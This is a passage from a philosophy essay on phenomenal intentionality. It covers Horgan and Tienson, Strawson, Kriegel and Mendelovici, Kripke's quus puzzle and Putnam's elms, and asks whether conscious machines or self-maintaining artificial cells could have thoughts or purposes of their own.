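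The step from neurons to possible consciousness is the weak point. An electrode in the right place might also cause someone to think about the Eiffel Tower, but the electrode isn't a belief about Paris. Searle therefore has to say which ways of causing a conscious thought count, which is hard to do without assuming that the cause already has the right content. A functionalist will also doubt the second premise, because a man who wants water but has never heard of H₂O will answer some questions differently from a chemist. Searle would reply that the man's answers are only more behaviour, and that we would still have to ask what he means by them.

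### How experience might settle what a thought is about

Several later philosophers have argued that intentionality, or aboutness, comes from consciousness. In a 2002 paper, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that much of our intentionality comes solely from what our experience is like. They called this phenomenal intentionality. Galen Strawson, Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have defended related views.

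Horgan and Tienson start from the idea that causes and symbols alone don't settle what a thought is about. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached parts of a rabbit", since wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. Everything that causes the stranger to say the word fits both translations. Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking "there's a rabbit" is a different experience from thinking "there's a collection of undetached rabbit parts", so the stranger's experience settles what the stranger is thinking, even though the linguist can't observe it.

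The same answer works for the child who plays the number game without knowing noughts and crosses. On this view, her move counts as choosing a number because she was conscious of thinking about one.

Strawson points to a similar problem with causes. When someone sees a tree, the causes of the experience include the tree, the light from it and processes in the viewer's eye. A causal theory has to explain why the experience is about the tree rather than another of these causes. Strawson answers that the experience is about the tree because the viewer experiences it as a tree.

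All this assumes that thinking has a character of its own, beyond any pictures or inner speech that go with it. Strawson supports the assumption with an example in which Jacques, who speaks French, and Jack, who doesn't, listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different, and the obvious explanation is that only Jacques understands.

Horgan and Tienson also imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences exactly match those of an ordinary person. If the person is playing chess and sees a knight attacking her queen, it also seems to the brain that a knight is attacking its queen, but the brain is wrong. Because the brain has never had any contact with chess, they conclude that some of its thoughts get their content from experience alone. They allow that surroundings may still determine which particular knight a person is thinking about. Davidson's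 duplicate would therefore have thoughts from its first moment, which is easier to believe than that its sensible talk isn't about anything.

### Thinking without being conscious of it

If aboutness comes from experience, it isn't clear how unconscious thoughts and beliefs can be about anything. Yet much thinking seems to be unconscious. A chess player gives up on a problem, goes for a walk, and suddenly sees the answer. People also keep their beliefs while they are asleep.

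Supporters of the view have given different replies. Strawson accepts that a dreamless sleeper has dispositions to think certain things but no states that are about anything. He compares the sleeper to a CD in its box, which can produce music but has no music in it. Mendelovici thinks that a state has some of its contents only because of how the thinker would explain it, and she doesn't count unconscious states as about things in the basic sense. Kriegel proposed that an unconscious state is about whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to be about.

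Kriegel's reply preserves the most of what people ordinarily say, but it brings back much of Dennett's view. A sleeping player's belief that bishops move diagonally would depend on how an interpreter could best make sense of her. An ideal interpreter might also make good sense of a chess engine by treating one of its states as about a bishop. The engine's state could then be about bishops in the same way as the sleeper's belief, and she would differ from the engine only in what happens when she wakes.

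### Whether experience is precise enough

Experience may also be too vague to do what the view requires of it. Kripke's puzzle about addition, which Dennett discussed, is a good test. Suppose a girl has never added a number as large as 57. Define a rule called quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus. If she meant plus, the right answer to "68 + 57" is 125, but if she meant quus, it is 5. Kripke dismissed the suggestion that meaning plus has a special feel. Even if she got a particular headache whenever she added, she couldn't tell from the headache how to answer a new question.

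Horgan and Tienson's supporters can reply that the experience of thinking about addition differs from a headache because it is already about addition. Their reply is consistent, and people do feel that they know what they mean. But they take for granted the fact that Kripke wanted to understand. It is also hard to see how a moment's experience could determine the answers to infinitely many sums.

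Hilary Putnam raised a different problem in the 1970s. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was just a large tree that loses its leaves. The word "elm" still meant elms when he used it, because other speakers knew the difference. Horgan and Tienson can leave this part of meaning to the speaker's surroundings. Mendelovici concedes more, saying that the content in the experience is often much thinner than we suppose. A player who thinks "that's mate" has a thin thought that doesn't run through the definition of checkmate, though she would explain it by that definition if asked.

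These replies weaken the argument against machines. If a person's thoughts get much of their content from surroundings, other speakers and a readiness to give explanations, a machine might draw on the same sources. Experience could still supply something essential, such as the difference between thinking about a number and thinking about a square, but most of the detail in our thoughts would come from these other sources.

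Being conscious of a chess game isn't enough to give someone a purpose in it. A bored spectator can follow every move without caring who wins. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality can add that some experiences are felt as wanting, such as a player's longing to win. On this view, a real desire requires consciousness, but not every conscious being would have one.

### Machines that do more than run a program

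If purposes begin with life, putting a chess program into a robot with cameras and a battery does little to give it purposes of its own. A machine would have to produce and protect itself through its own activity. It wouldn't need to contain a program, and the account of Barandiaran and colleagues doesn't require it to be made of living tissue. An artificial cell built in a laboratory could have purposes of its own once it began to maintain itself, whatever its makers wanted it for.

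Searle allows that a machine with the same relevant powers as a brain could think. Bishop and Nasuto combine the two approaches, holding that consciousness depends on physical processes that organise themselves through metabolism. Like Lerchner, they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. None of them can yet say which physical features would be enough for a machine to think or be conscious.

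The theory of phenomenal intentionality leaves open what makes a thing conscious. Chalmers has argued that a silicon system with the same detailed organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. If he is right, some computers could have thoughts of their own because their organisation made them conscious. On Searle's view, the same computers would have neither experiences nor thoughts. Phenomenal intentionality therefore rules out real desire in a chess engine only if we also assume that the engine isn't conscious. Few people would dispute that assumption for a classical engine, but it would need an argument for more complex machines.

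The two approaches can also disagree about the same machine. An artificial bacterium that felt nothing might have a purpose of its own according to the account that starts from life, but it would have no desires according to the one that starts from consciousness. A conscious chess computer made of parts that never wore out might long to win and have thoughts about checkmates it hadn't yet found. Jonas would have to say that it had no real purpose, because it didn't need to keep itself in existence.
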